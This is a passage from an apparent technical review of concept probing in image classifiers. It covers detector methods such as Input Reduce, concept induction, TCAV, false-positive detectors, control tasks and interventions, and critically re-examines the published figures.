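Most of the 10,500 were probably individual positions in flattened feature maps. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, list networks with 421,000 to 561,000 parameters for the same train images. A network of that size can't connect 10,000 inputs to a dense layer of more than about 55 units. If the 2021 networks were similar, the mapping networks were largely position-sensitive probes on the last convolutional output, with a few dense units added.

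A procedure called Input Reduce searches for a smaller set of inputs:

1. Start at the layer nearest the output and train a mapping network on all its units.
2. Rank the inputs by importance, remove the least important 20% and train again. Repeat this, and keep the set with the best accuracy on the validation images, or the smaller set if two are equally good.
3. Move one layer towards the input, add all of that layer's units to the best set so far, and repeat the removals.
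4. Stop when a layer brings no improvement.

On average the selected sets contained 5% of the original inputs, with similar accuracy:

| Network and concept | Accuracy, all inputs | Accuracy, selected inputs | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, war train | 97.2% | 99.3% | 4 |
| A, empty train | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2 |
| A, freight wagon | 93.7% | 92.6% | 453 |
| B, long train | 96.7% | 97.0% | 534 |
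| B, freight wagon | 96.8% | 96.3% | 2,374 |
| C, rural train | 98.2% | 99.2% | 7 |
| C, mixed train | 94.8% | 97.5% | 14 |
| C, freight wagon | 94.6% | 95.0% | 519 |

With only 800 images to fit over 10,000 weights, a detector picks up accidental patterns, so removing inputs can raise its accuracy. Two units are enough to detect "empty train", one of the two ways to belong to type A, but detecting freight wagons takes hundreds of inputs in every network. If the dense layers were as small as the parameter counts suggest, these larger sets must include convolutional activations. So the best inputs for a concept are not always in the dense layers, even in a study that people might cite in favour of probing there.

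De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used the selected detectors to generate explanations such as "this is type B because it is a long train and a freight train". In 85.5% of cases for network A, 94.2% for B and 90.6% for C, all the explanations for an image used correctly detected concepts. They caution that the explanations are plausible justifications and don't necessarily describe how the network reached its answer.

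### Naming the units of a scene classifier

Dalal and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They start with a unit and look for a concept that describes it.

Their network is a ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50, with a hidden dense layer of 64 units. They trained it on 6,187 photographs from ten scene categories, including bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers, and it classified 86.5% of the validation images correctly. The method then has four steps:

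1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and find each unit's maximum activation.
2. Put photographs that reach at least 80% of this maximum in a positive set and those that reach at most 20% in a negative set.
3. Use logical reasoning to find a concept that fits the positive set and not the negative one.
4. Search Google Images for the concept and check whether the new pictures activate the unit.

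The third step, concept induction, uses a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The photographs come with lists of the objects they show, and a program matches these names to classes in the hierarchy. For a positive set *P*, a negative set *N* and background knowledge *K*, the reasoner looks for an expression *E* that follows from *K* for every image in *P* and for no image in *N*. Usually there is no perfect expression, so it ranks candidates by

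$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p\in P : K\models E(p)\}| + |\{n\in N : K\not\models E(n)\}|}{|P\cup N|}$$

Every active unit's best label had a coverage above 0.96, but high coverage is weak evidence that a label fits. Few images come close to a unit's maximum activation, so the positive sets are smaller than the negative ones. With 10 positive and 990 negative images, a label that fits no image would have a coverage of 0.99. One unit received the label "paper towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new pictures of those objects activated it.

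This makes the fourth step essential. Dalal and colleagues count a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its new images activate the unit. Fourteen of the 64 units did not respond to any image, and 20 of the other 50 had confirmed labels.

ResNet-50 has no hidden dense layer, so the 64-unit layer was added to it. How much information about position this layer can keep depends on how it connects to the last feature maps. Dalal and colleagues give the layer's size but don't say whether averaging or flattening comes before it. Averaging would give the layer 131,072 weights, while flattening would give it about 6.4 million, with separate weights for every position. The results therefore cannot show whether a dense layer suits probing because it has lost position, since they are equally compatible with a layer that kept it.

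### Sensitivity and specificity

A confirmed label may still describe a unit badly, because confirmation ignores how the unit responds to everything else. Sensitivity is the share of images with the concept that activate the unit. Specificity is the share of images without it that leave the unit inactive. Two confirmed labels have almost the same sensitivity and very different specificity:

| Label | Target images that activate the unit | Other images that activate it |
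|---|---|---|
| cross_walk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| building | 89.0% | 72.3% |

Suppose one photograph in ten shows the concept. If the "cross_walk" unit is active, the probability of a crossing rises from 10% to about 25%. An active "building" unit is very weak evidence of a building, since it raises the probability only to 12%.

Dalal and colleagues tested the confirmed labels on images they had set aside. For crossings, the average activation was 4.17 on 47 target images and 0.67 on the others. For buildings it was 2.08 against 1.81, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.0995). The other 19 labels passed this test, but passing it does not guarantee high specificity. The unit for "central reservation" passed easily because its activations were about twice as strong on the target images, even though it was also active on 85% of other images.

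The percentages need a correction. The 2023 paper counts an image as activating a unit if the activation reaches 80% of the unit's maximum. For the crossing unit, that threshold is 8.72. If 91.5% of the held-out images had reached it, as the paper states, their average activation would have been at least 7.98, but it was 4.17. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the results down by threshold and reports nearly the same percentages for any activation above zero.

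Raising the threshold improves specificity:

| Other images that exceed the threshold | Above 0 | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross_walk | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| building | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |

The gain comes with lower sensitivity. For the crossing unit, 40% of the maximum is 4.36, but the median activation on held-out pictures of crossings was 4.13, so a detector with this threshold would give few false alarms but miss more than half of the crossings. Combining the 88.7% from one threshold with the 1.5% from another is therefore misleading.

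Some apparent false alarms may also be correct. Images count as "other" if they came from a search for a different label, so a picture found by searching for "skyscraper" counts as a false alarm if it activates the "building" unit. To check, Dalal and colleagues paid people to complete the object labels of 1,050 photographs. They then tested two building units together. Both were active on 43.4% of the other Google images, but on 11.5% of the photographs without a building label. The two collections differ in more than their labels, so this comparison doesn't measure the error exactly, but it suggests that the Google figures understate specificity for broad concepts.

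### From single units to the whole layer

Requiring several units to be active at once makes a detector more specific. One "skyscraper" unit was active on 98.7% of skyscraper pictures and 70.4% of others. When Dalal and colleagues required four such units to be active together, these figures fell to 80.6% and 13.1%. This rule weights the units equally, whereas a trained detector can give each one its own weight.

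Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, trained such detectors on all 64 activations. Linear detectors for 69 concepts proposed by concept induction averaged 91.5% accuracy on test images. Some of these concepts had failed as labels for single units, so a failed label does not mean that the layer lacks the concept. Nonlinear detectors averaged the same accuracy on this layer, although De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite had argued that linear combinations are generally insufficient for human concepts.

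The detectors may respond to broader concepts than their labels suggest. Dalal and colleagues also asked GPT-4, a language model, to name each unit after comparing the objects in its positive and negative images. GPT-4 called the crossing unit "Street Scene". Pictures found with that label activated the unit 92.1% of the time and other pictures 29.9%, nearly the same as for "cross_walk". "Street" is one of the ten categories the network learned, so the unit might respond to streets in general, and to crossings because they occur in streets.

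GPT-4's labels were confirmed for 27 units, seven more than concept induction's, and many of them were scene categories such as "Kitchen" and "Bathroom". Scene labels are to be expected in the layer directly before the network chooses among ten scenes, because training favours activations that separate those scenes. Detecting an object is useful only to the extent that it helps separate them.

### Comparing layers

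Finding the best layer for a detector requires training the same kind of detector on several layers. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio did this in 2016 with linear classifier probes, which predicted the same categories as the network itself. In the image classifiers they tested, the probes' accuracy generally rose with depth.

This doesn't mean that deeper layers contain more information about the categories. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so it can't add anything about the image. If *C* is any property of the image and $a_l$ the activations of layer *l*, their mutual information satisfies

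$$I(C;a_{l+1}) \le I(C;a_l)$$

provided that layer *l* + 1 has no other input. What increases with depth is how easily a linear classifier can read the categories. Alain and Bengio's result concerns exactly the properties that the network was trained to separate, and there is no reason to expect the same increase for a property that training ignores.

Been Kim and her co-workers extended the comparison to concepts chosen by the user. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), starts from a concept activation vector *v*, which they fit at one layer to separate images of the concept from random images. It then measures how the score $h_k$ of category *k*, before conversion to a probability, would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

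$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a_l(x))\cdot v$$

For images of zebras and the concept "striped", a positive *S* means that moving an image's activations slightly towards "striped" would raise its zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which *S* is positive. Kim and her co-workers repeat the procedure with many sets of random images and discard a concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

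A detector's accuracy measures whether the concept is decodable, while its TCAV score measures whether the category score is sensitive to the direction the detector found. In the last layer before the category scores, $h_k = w_k\cdot a + b_k$, so the gradient is $w_k$ and *S* has the same sign for every image. The TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1 (unless *S* is exactly zero). This applies to the 2,048 averages of ResNet-50 and to fc7 in AlexNet, if the activations are taken after ReLU. Earlier layers allow intermediate scores because the ReLUs between them and the category scores make the gradient depend on the image.

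Kim and her colleagues compared layers in two Google classifiers. Detectors for colours were accurate throughout the network, while detectors for objects improved in later layers. This matches Fong and Vedaldi's results. The first convolutional layer already has colour filters, but a linear detector for objects works only after the network has combined edges and parts.

Something similar happens in networks that play board games. Pálsson and Björnsson's *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* describes work on Go in which linear probes found simple patterns of stones more easily in earlier layers, and concepts from players' commentary more easily in later ones. In a network for the game Hex, the final layers represented short-term planning in the endgame, while the middle layers represented long-term planning. So the most abstract concepts are not always easiest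 to find in the final layers.

If the best layer varies with the concept, it can be chosen separately for each one. In *Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) propose an automatic method that rates a layer by how informative and how regular its activations are with respect to the concept. The two criteria can favour different layers, because information cannot increase with depth, while the activations may become easier to separate. Input Reduce (2021) combines units from several layers instead of choosing one.

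### What a dense layer can discard

A small example shows how one dense layer can make one concept easier to detect and another impossible. Suppose the last convolutional maps have been reduced to three numbers for each train. The numbers *c* and *d* are 1 if the first and second wagons contain a circle, and *r* is 1 if the train has an open roof. The dense layer has two units:

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d),\qquad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c)$$

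If all eight combinations of *c*, *d* and *r* are equally common, the best linear detectors reach these accuracies:

| Concept | On *c*, *d* and *r* | On the dense layer |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one wagon has a circle | 75% | 100% |
| Open roof | 100% | 50% |

No linear detector on the first three numbers can identify trains with exactly one circle, because the effect of *c* on the answer reverses with the value of *d*, and vice versa. On the dense layer, *u* + *v* gives the answer. The roof has a weight of zero in both dense units, so the dense layer contains no information about it, and even a larger or nonlinear detector could not recover it.

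In a trained network, the weights for an irrelevant feature are seldom exactly zero. They may keep some of their random starting values, or the feature may share channels with something useful. The dense layer then contains a weak signal for the feature, and a detector needs enough examples to distinguish it from stronger variation. A detector's failure is therefore evidence that a concept is hard to read from a layer, but much weaker evidence that the layer has lost it completely.

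Zeiler and Fergus's test with partly covered dog faces suggests that this kind of loss occurs in the dense layers of an ordinary classifier. The dense layer may be the best layer to probe for a concept close to the training categories, such as "bathroom fixture" in a scene classifier. The last convolutional layer, or an earlier one, is often a safer starting point for a detail that the categories do not require.

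### How much data a detector needs, and how good it must be

Dense layers are often small, which is a practical advantage regardless of abstraction or position. A linear detector with 64 inputs has 64 weights and a constant to fit, while one on the flattened 7 × 7 × 2,048 maps has over 100,000 weights. When there are at least as many weights as examples, a linear detector can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. With 64 inputs, a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed above 65 examples. The train classifier has 10,480 inputs and only 800 training images, so only its accuracy on separate test images is informative. Averaging the convolutional maps leaves 2,048 inputs, which gives much the same advantage without using a dense layer.

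The number of labelled examples used to train detectors varies widely. The mapping networks needed 800 images, and Dalal and colleagues collected at most about 200 per label. Pálsson and Björnsson used a million chess positions to have enough data for their more complex detectors. According to de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, researchers have often relied on intuition to decide how many examples to use, although obtaining labelled data is usually the most demanding part of probing. They studied the effects of the number of examples, the size of the probed network, the reuse of its training images and label quality. Their experiments cover eight networks, six image collections and five kinds of detector, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks.

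They also trained a linear model to predict each collection's concepts directly from the images. It was 84% accurate for the traffic signs but only 52% accurate for the trains, which is hardly better than guessing. A probe accuracy of 90% would therefore show that the network had made the train concepts much easier for a linear model to predict, but it would show little about the sign concepts, which a linear model can predict almost as well from the pixels alone.

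Poor labels affect both the training of a detector and the measurement of its success. Suppose a detector is right in a share *a* of cases, and a share η of the test labels is wrong at random. Its measured accuracy is then

$$a(1-\eta)+(1-a)\eta$$

A detector that is right 95% of the time would score only 86% if one test label in ten were wrong. A researcher who compared this score with that for a cleanly labelled concept might conclude that the layer represents the first concept less well, even though only the labels differ. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found the labels in a widely used collection of bird photographs so noisy that they relabelled part of it for their experiments. Random errors average out during training if there are enough examples, but systematic errors do not. If annotators consistently overlook small or distant crossings, a detector learns to overlook them too, and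 its mistakes will be scored as correct because the test labels contain the same errors.

Even perfect labels cover only concepts that someone thought to define. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats this as a basic limit of probing, because a detector can confirm a concept the researcher looked for but can't reveal an unexpected one. Concept induction widens the search to two million classes, but it can only propose concepts that follow from the objects listed for each photograph. If a unit responded to the contrast across an image or the position of its lines, the method would still name the unit after an object.

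## Tests of whether a detector reads its concept

A detector can score well without responding to its concept, like the collar detector that picks up sofas. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) measured how accurate a detector can be when none of its positive training images contain the concept.

### Detectors trained on false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and recorded activations from the first block of its last convolutional stage. Their concepts were 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, from Broden, the labelled dataset used in Network Dissection. For each concept, they trained a linear detector on 50 images with the object and 50 without it, then tested it on 100 of each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

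They then built a second detector for the same concept. For horses, the steps were:

1. Run the first detector on more images that contain no horse.
2. Collect 50 images that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a new detector to separate these false positives from the original 50 images without horses.
4. Test the new detector on the same test images as the first, half of which do show horses.

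The standard detectors averaged 81%, which is 31 percentage points better than guessing, and the false-positive detectors averaged 74%, which is 24 points better. The average cosine similarity between the two detectors for a concept was 0.62. Detectors for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44.

An accuracy of 74%, or even 81%, is therefore poor evidence that a detector has found its concept. Higher accuracy is stronger evidence, because a detector of pastures can identify horses 99% of the time only if nearly every horse in the test images stands on a pasture and almost none of the images without horses show one.

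The similarity of 0.62 needs more caution because the second detector was trained only on images that the first had classified as positive. This selection would produce some similarity even if the first detector's direction were random, and repeating the procedure with random directions would show how much. The shared features also need not belong to the background, since many of the false positives for dogs seem to share features of living animals. A detector that responds to animals in general is not specific to dogs, but it still responds to the dog in an image rather than the lawn.

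If the false-positive vector $v_{fp}$ contains mostly unwanted features, one can subtract its share from the standard vector $v$ (both of length 1):

$$v' = v-(v_{fp}\cdot v)\,v_{fp}$$

Suppose one channel responds to wheels and another to roads. With $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $v_{fp}=(0,\,1)$, the subtraction gives (0.6, 0), which leaves only the wheels. For the real car detector, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues synthesised images that matched each vector. The images for the standard vector contained vegetation and stretches of road, which were much fainter after the subtraction. They caution that adding difficult negative images to the training set might work better.

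The false-positive procedure requires only a list of activations, so it would work on a dense layer too. The underlying problem remains, because the photographs show horses on pastures whichever layer one probes. A dense layer might discard information about the pasture, or keep it because it helps distinguish the training categories. The figures of 81% and 74% come from one convolutional block, so a layer such as fc7 would need its own measurement.

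### One weight per channel

The standard detectors in this experiment are position-sensitive probes. For an input of 224 × 224 pixels, the block outputs 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, and a linear detector on the flattened maps computes

$$v\cdot z=\sum_{c}\sum_{h,w} v_{c,h,w}\,z_{c,h,w}$$

To make it a translation-invariant probe, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues require the weight to be the same at every position, $v_{c,h,w}=\alpha_c$. The weight then moves outside the inner sum:

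$$v\cdot z=\sum_c \alpha_c\sum_{h,w} z_{c,h,w}=\sum_c \alpha_c\,s_c$$

Here $s_c$ is the sum of channel *c* over all positions, or 49 times its average. Training a detector on these sums is equivalent to training it after global average pooling, apart from the scale of the weights.

| | Weights | Weights per training image (100 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weight at each position | 100,352 | 1,004 |
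| One weight per channel | 2,048 | 20 |

With separate weights, the detectors classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts. When there are a thousand weights for each image, a vast number of directions can do this, so the data alone do not determine which one results. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that two common optimisation methods produced clearly different weights from the same images. Pooling rules out most of these directions, but 2,048 weights can still fit 100 images perfectly in many ways.

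With pooling, the detector also doesn't have to learn from examples that a wheel on the left and a wheel on the right are the same thing. Bäuerle and colleagues saw a related benefit without using labels. They found fewer groups of similar images when they kept the positions.

### A building detector that responds to corners

To see which parts of an image a detector responds to, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues split its score into one contribution for each position:

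$$\phi(h,w)=\frac{b}{HW}+\sum_c v_{c,h,w}\,z_{c,h,w}$$

where *b* is the detector's constant and *HW* the number of positions. The contributions add up exactly to the score before σ. Enlarged and laid over the photograph, they form a map of the evidence.

Maps for the car detector often highlighted wheels and road, while those for the building detector often highlighted an upper corner of the image, where there was no building. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the corner indicates whether the photograph shows sky, and so whether it was taken outdoors. This would explain a good score on ordinary photographs, but the detector could fail on a building that fills the frame.

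Pooling made the corner pattern much less common, and the evidence matched the building better. This makes sense because a position-sensitive probe can give a sky channel a large weight in the corners and none elsewhere. Buildings tend to be in the middle of a photograph, so the corners may be where sky is most often visible.

However, some of the pattern remained. A pooled detector gives each channel the same weight at every position, so its map can highlight a corner only if some channel is more active there. An ordinary sky channel would highlight the entire sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore suspect that some channels combine image content with position information from the padding, like the left and right channels constructed earlier.

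These maps require activations with rows and columns. On a dense layer, a researcher would instead have to cover parts of the photograph and record how the detector's score changes.

### Scores for alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared five ways to fit a detector. The first was the standard classifier. The second subtracted the average activations of images without the concept from those of images with it. The third trained the detector to reproduce the object's outline. The fourth mixed the classifier and outline vectors in equal parts, and the fifth trained one vector on both tasks together.

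They tested each kind with separate weights and with one weight per channel. In addition to ordinary accuracy, they measured accuracy after replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, and the share of the positive evidence that lay inside the object's outline. In each cell, the first figure is for separate weights and the second for one weight per channel:

| Detector | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Evidence inside the object |
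|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 82.9%, 84.8% | 55.1%, 57.1% | 16.1%, 18.6% |
| Difference of averages | 80.4%, 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.9% | 14.3%, 15.5% |
| Outline | 63.3%, 72.8% | 59.0%, 60.7% | 23.1%, 22.5% |
| Equal mixture | 83.1%, 84.8% | 57.1%, 58.6% | 19.3%, 20.5% |
| Trained on both tasks | 81.5%, 82.1% | 54.4%, 54.7% | 14.7%, 15.2% |

Pooling raises both kinds of accuracy for every detector, with 49 times fewer weights. It also raises the share of evidence inside the object, except for the outline detector, where it falls slightly. But the standard classifier loses about 28 points when the backgrounds change, and pooling recovers only two of them. Dependence on position is therefore a smaller problem in these detectors than dependence on the surroundings.

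The drop may overstate that dependence. Pasting an object onto a random background leaves cut edges and mismatched light, which could produce activations unlike those of any ordinary photograph. The outline detector lost only about four points with separate weights, which suggests the pasted images are still readable, though the detector's accuracy was low to begin with. Its synthetic images and maps suggest it responds to surfaces such as shiny metal, which appear all over a car but don't distinguish it from other metal objects.

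The share of evidence inside the object also needs a baseline. If a map were spread evenly over the image, this share would equal the fraction of the image that the object fills, so a figure such as 18.6% is useful mainly for comparing detectors.

Another measure checks whether harmless changes to an image, such as mirroring it or turning it grey, alter the detector's score. If Δ*z* is the resulting change in the activations and *v* has length 1, the robustness is

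$$R = 1-\text{average of }\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z|}{\|\Delta z\|}$$

For mirroring, the standard classifier scores 0.989 with separate weights and 0.995 with pooling. A randomly chosen vector would score about 0.997, because almost any two directions in 100,352 dimensions are close to perpendicular. With separate weights, the standard classifier is thus about four times as sensitive to mirroring as a random direction. Some excess is acceptable, since a sensible detector must respond to something, but a robustness of 0.99 is not by itself evidence of invariance.

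### Concept vectors for one side of the image

A detector can also learn where its concept appeared in the training images. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced this effect deliberately in *Explaining Explainability*. They used Elements, a collection of artificial images in which they control the colour, shape, texture and position of every object. To get a vector for "stripes on the left", they trained a linear detector on positive images with striped objects only on the left. For photographs, where they could not move the objects, they greyed out either the middle or the edges.

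To visualise the result, they rearrange the vector into the shape of the feature maps and compute its length at each position:

$$S(h,w)=\sqrt{\sum_c v_{c,h,w}^2}$$

Where this value is close to zero, the activations barely affect the detector's score. The vectors for "red on the left" had large values on the left, and those for "red on the right" had them on the right.

When the training images did not restrict position, the average over 30 vectors was even across the image, but the individual vectors were uneven. Each vector for "striped" in an ImageNet-trained ResNet had its own pattern of strong and weak positions, which changed with the random images used as negatives. A single position-sensitive detector may therefore favour certain positions by accident, and averaging the maps of many detectors would hide this.

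Using vectors specific to one side of the image also changes TCAV results. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on categories such as "striped triangles on the left". TCAV scores for this category were high for "striped", "triangle" and the left-hand versions of both, but scores for the right-hand versions often did not differ significantly from those for random vectors. The ordinary "striped" vector alone would have suggested that stripes matter to this category wherever they appear.

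In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues found categories, such as anemone fish, for which the middle and edge versions of a concept gave TCAV scores on opposite sides of the random baseline. These are selected examples, and grey areas make the photographs unusual in other ways, but the examples show that one TCAV score can hide opposite effects in different parts of the image.

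Besides position, a correlated concept can also get mixed into a concept vector. In another version of Elements, every red object was a triangle, though triangles also came in other colours. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the category "striped triangles". But the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not depend on red.

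A detector's score also depends on the negatives, the images chosen as examples without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues probed a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, for features that dermatologists look for. The detectors scored only 50–65% with random images as negatives, and 60–75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. Detectors for irrelevant features, such as a ruler in the picture, scored 80–90%. The easiest concept to detect may thus be irrelevant to the medical question.

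### Control tasks with random labels

A sufficiently flexible detector can learn its labels largely by itself, with little help from the network it probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this in language models. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a detector has to identify each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network had no reason to learn these tags, so a detector that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which tag. The difference between the two results is the detector's selectivity:

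$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A detector with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so we learn little about the network from its 95% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear detectors were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task.

Critics have questioned both parts of the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is a memory exercise that does not resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest description of the labels given the activations, so a detector that has to learn a lot gets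 a worse result.

The other objection is to the assumption that random labels cannot be present in the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Selectivity would rank this method last, although the paper's other experiments suggested that it learned the least on its own. The activations apparently contained enough information about each word's identity to make the random tags easy to predict.

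The same difficulty arises with images. If each photograph gets its own random label, no detector can predict the labels of new photographs, so the test only measures how well a detector fits its training set. A closer equivalent assigns a random "yes" or "no" to each ImageNet category and tests the detector on new photographs from the same categories. But the dense layers of a classifier separate these categories well. On the 1,000 outputs of AlexNet's fc8, for example, a linear detector could give every "yes" category a positive weight and every "no" category a negative one. A high score would then reflect what the layer contains rather than an overly flexible detector.

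The control also fails to catch the problem seen in the false-positive detectors. A linear horse detector that responds to pastures would still have high selectivity, because it would succeed on the real labels and fail on random ones.

### Testing at positions left out of training

One can check whether a detector has tied its concept to certain places by training it on images with the concept in some positions and testing it on images with the concept in others. Biscione and Bowers did this with entire networks, but the test is just as useful for a detector on a fixed network.

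Suppose a dense layer has one unit that responds to cups on the left and another that responds to cups on the right:

| Image | Activations | Detector trained on the left, weights (1, 0) | Detector trained on both sides, weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the left | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Cup on the right | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 |
| No cup | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The detector trained on the left makes no errors on new images with cups on the left but misses every cup on the right. An ordinary test set drawn from the same photographs as the training set would not reveal this failure. The last column shows that the layer contains the concept on the right, so the failure comes from the combination of the training images and the layer's dependence on position. A detector trained on both sides is therefore a necessary comparison. If that detector also fails on the right, the information may be missing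 or hard to read there.

The images without the concept need other objects in the same places. Otherwise the detector could succeed just by responding to whether one side of the picture is empty.

Nicolson and colleagues came close to this test when they compared the scores that a single concept vector gives to images with stripes on the left and images with stripes on the right. They report that the two sets of scores were separated. They deliberately restricted position in the training sets for their vectors, so the comparison shows that the effect can occur, but not how often ordinary detectors fail in new positions.

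A position-sensitive probe on feature maps has an obvious reason to fail this test, because its training images give it little information about the concept's channels on the other side. A dense layer has no rows or columns, so if a detector on it fails, the cause must be activations that change as the object moves, which counting weights cannot measure. Lee and colleagues found that AlexNet activations stayed highly similar when objects moved, which makes some transfer plausible. But they could still decode position from the activations almost perfectly, and a detector fitted to objects on one side might pick up that information too.

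### Changing activations and watching the output

The tests so far examine what a detector responds to. To find out whether the network uses the same information, one has to change the activations and let the remaining layers compute a new answer:

$$a' = a+\varepsilon v$$

If *v* represents a concept that the network uses for a category, a positive ε should raise that category's score and a negative one should lower it. TCAV uses the gradient to estimate the effect of a very small change, whereas an intervention measures the effect of a change of a chosen size. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite have also worked on modifying a network's perception of human-defined concepts.

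The train pictures allow a specific prediction about the detector for reinforced wagons. A train with a passenger car and a reinforced wagon is a war train, and therefore type A. If the detector has found the right direction, adding that direction to the network's activations should move its answer towards type A when the pictured train has a passenger car but no reinforced wagon and is not already type A. It should have less effect when the train has no passenger car. A vector that only represents "type A" would raise the type A score in both cases.

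Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues made a similar comparison with the dog vector and all 1,000 ImageNet categories, using gradients instead of larger changes. Moving towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, while most other categories stayed near the 50% expected of an irrelevant direction. So even imperfect detectors captured something specific to dogs. But in several other late layers, the dog breeds did not stand out. Linear detectors can usually separate concepts well in late layers, so the researchers attribute this result to vectors that represent the concept poorly. Choosing the layer with the highest detector accuracy could therefore yield one of these vectors.

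A large ε can change the activations into ones that no photograph would cause, and the network's response to those may mean little. Nicolson and colleagues typically limit their changes to 1% of the average length of the activation vectors. Changes of the same length in random directions provide a baseline.

In the last layer before the category scores, an intervention gives no information beyond the gradient, because the score changes by exactly $\varepsilon\,w_k\cdot v$ for every image.

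A successful intervention still doesn't prove that *v* represents the intended concept. If the vector for "horse" is partly a vector for "pasture", and the network uses pastures to recognise horses, the horse score will rise. Interventions therefore work best alongside tests on new backgrounds. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), for example, checks both whether its detectors learned the visual concept or quirks of the data, and whether the learned direction affects the model's output. It then compares the detectors' accuracy with the model's own answers to distinguish failures of perception from failures to use what was perceived.

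### Species information in concept scores

The outputs of concept detectors can also contain far more than the concepts. This matters most in concept bottleneck models, which compute a score for each concept and then predict the category from these scores. Someone who sees a wrong score for "curved beak" should be able to correct it and get a better prediction. Unlike probes, these detectors are trained together with the network.

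*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines these models on their standard test, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The usual version has 112 concepts and gives all photographs of a species the same labels, based on a majority vote. These labels agree with the annotations of the individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, partly because the relevant part of the bird is often hidden. A detector that exactly matched the individual annotations would therefore score about 82%. The common models reach concept accuracies near 95%, which is possible only if their detectors use clues to the species.

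To estimate how much the concepts should reveal about the species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotations of individual photographs. The best one identified the species in 37.5% of cases. They then trained concept detectors with different receptive fields and fitted a linear classifier that predicted the species from the concept scores alone:

| Receptive field | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
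|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting each feature to a 33-pixel patch lowers species accuracy by 29 points. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information comes from outside such patches. Because nearly 43 of the 72 points remain, the figures support a narrower claim, that larger regions account for most of the accuracy above 37.5%. The reference is also not fully comparable, because the detectors in the table learned from species-wide labels. With labels for individual photographs, the 33-pixel version reached only 25%. Changing the network can also alter more than its receptive field.

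The training objective also affects how well a detector reads its concept. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the 33-pixel network to predict species and concepts together, species accuracy from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Small patches let us check where the evidence for a concept lies. With species-wide labels, the strongest patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The detectors often used the head as evidence for the body, wings or tail, because the head identifies the species and the species determines all the labels. With labels for individual photographs, the strongest patch was in the right place for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts. Local features alone therefore don't ensure that a detector uses evidence from the right part.

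For models without small patches, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. They tested a concept embedding model, which passes a vector for each concept to the species classifier in addition to the score. The concept score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, compared with about 0.017 for a random blur of the image. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so the blur removed evidence that the model used but the concept scores barely reflected.

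The same risk applies to a detector on a dense layer. If nearly all dogs of one breed in the training photographs wear collars, the detector can learn to detect the breed instead of collars. The blurring test also works here because it changes only the photograph.

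## Networks whose task depends on position

Object classification is a favourable case for the position claim because the task seldom requires position information. If a cup moves from the left of a photograph to the right, the correct label is still "cup". Late layers turned out to contain a good deal of position information anyway.

A network that chooses actions, by contrast, has to preserve the location of objects at least until it has selected an action. In a board game, a maze or a video game, moving one object by a single square can turn the best move into a bad one.

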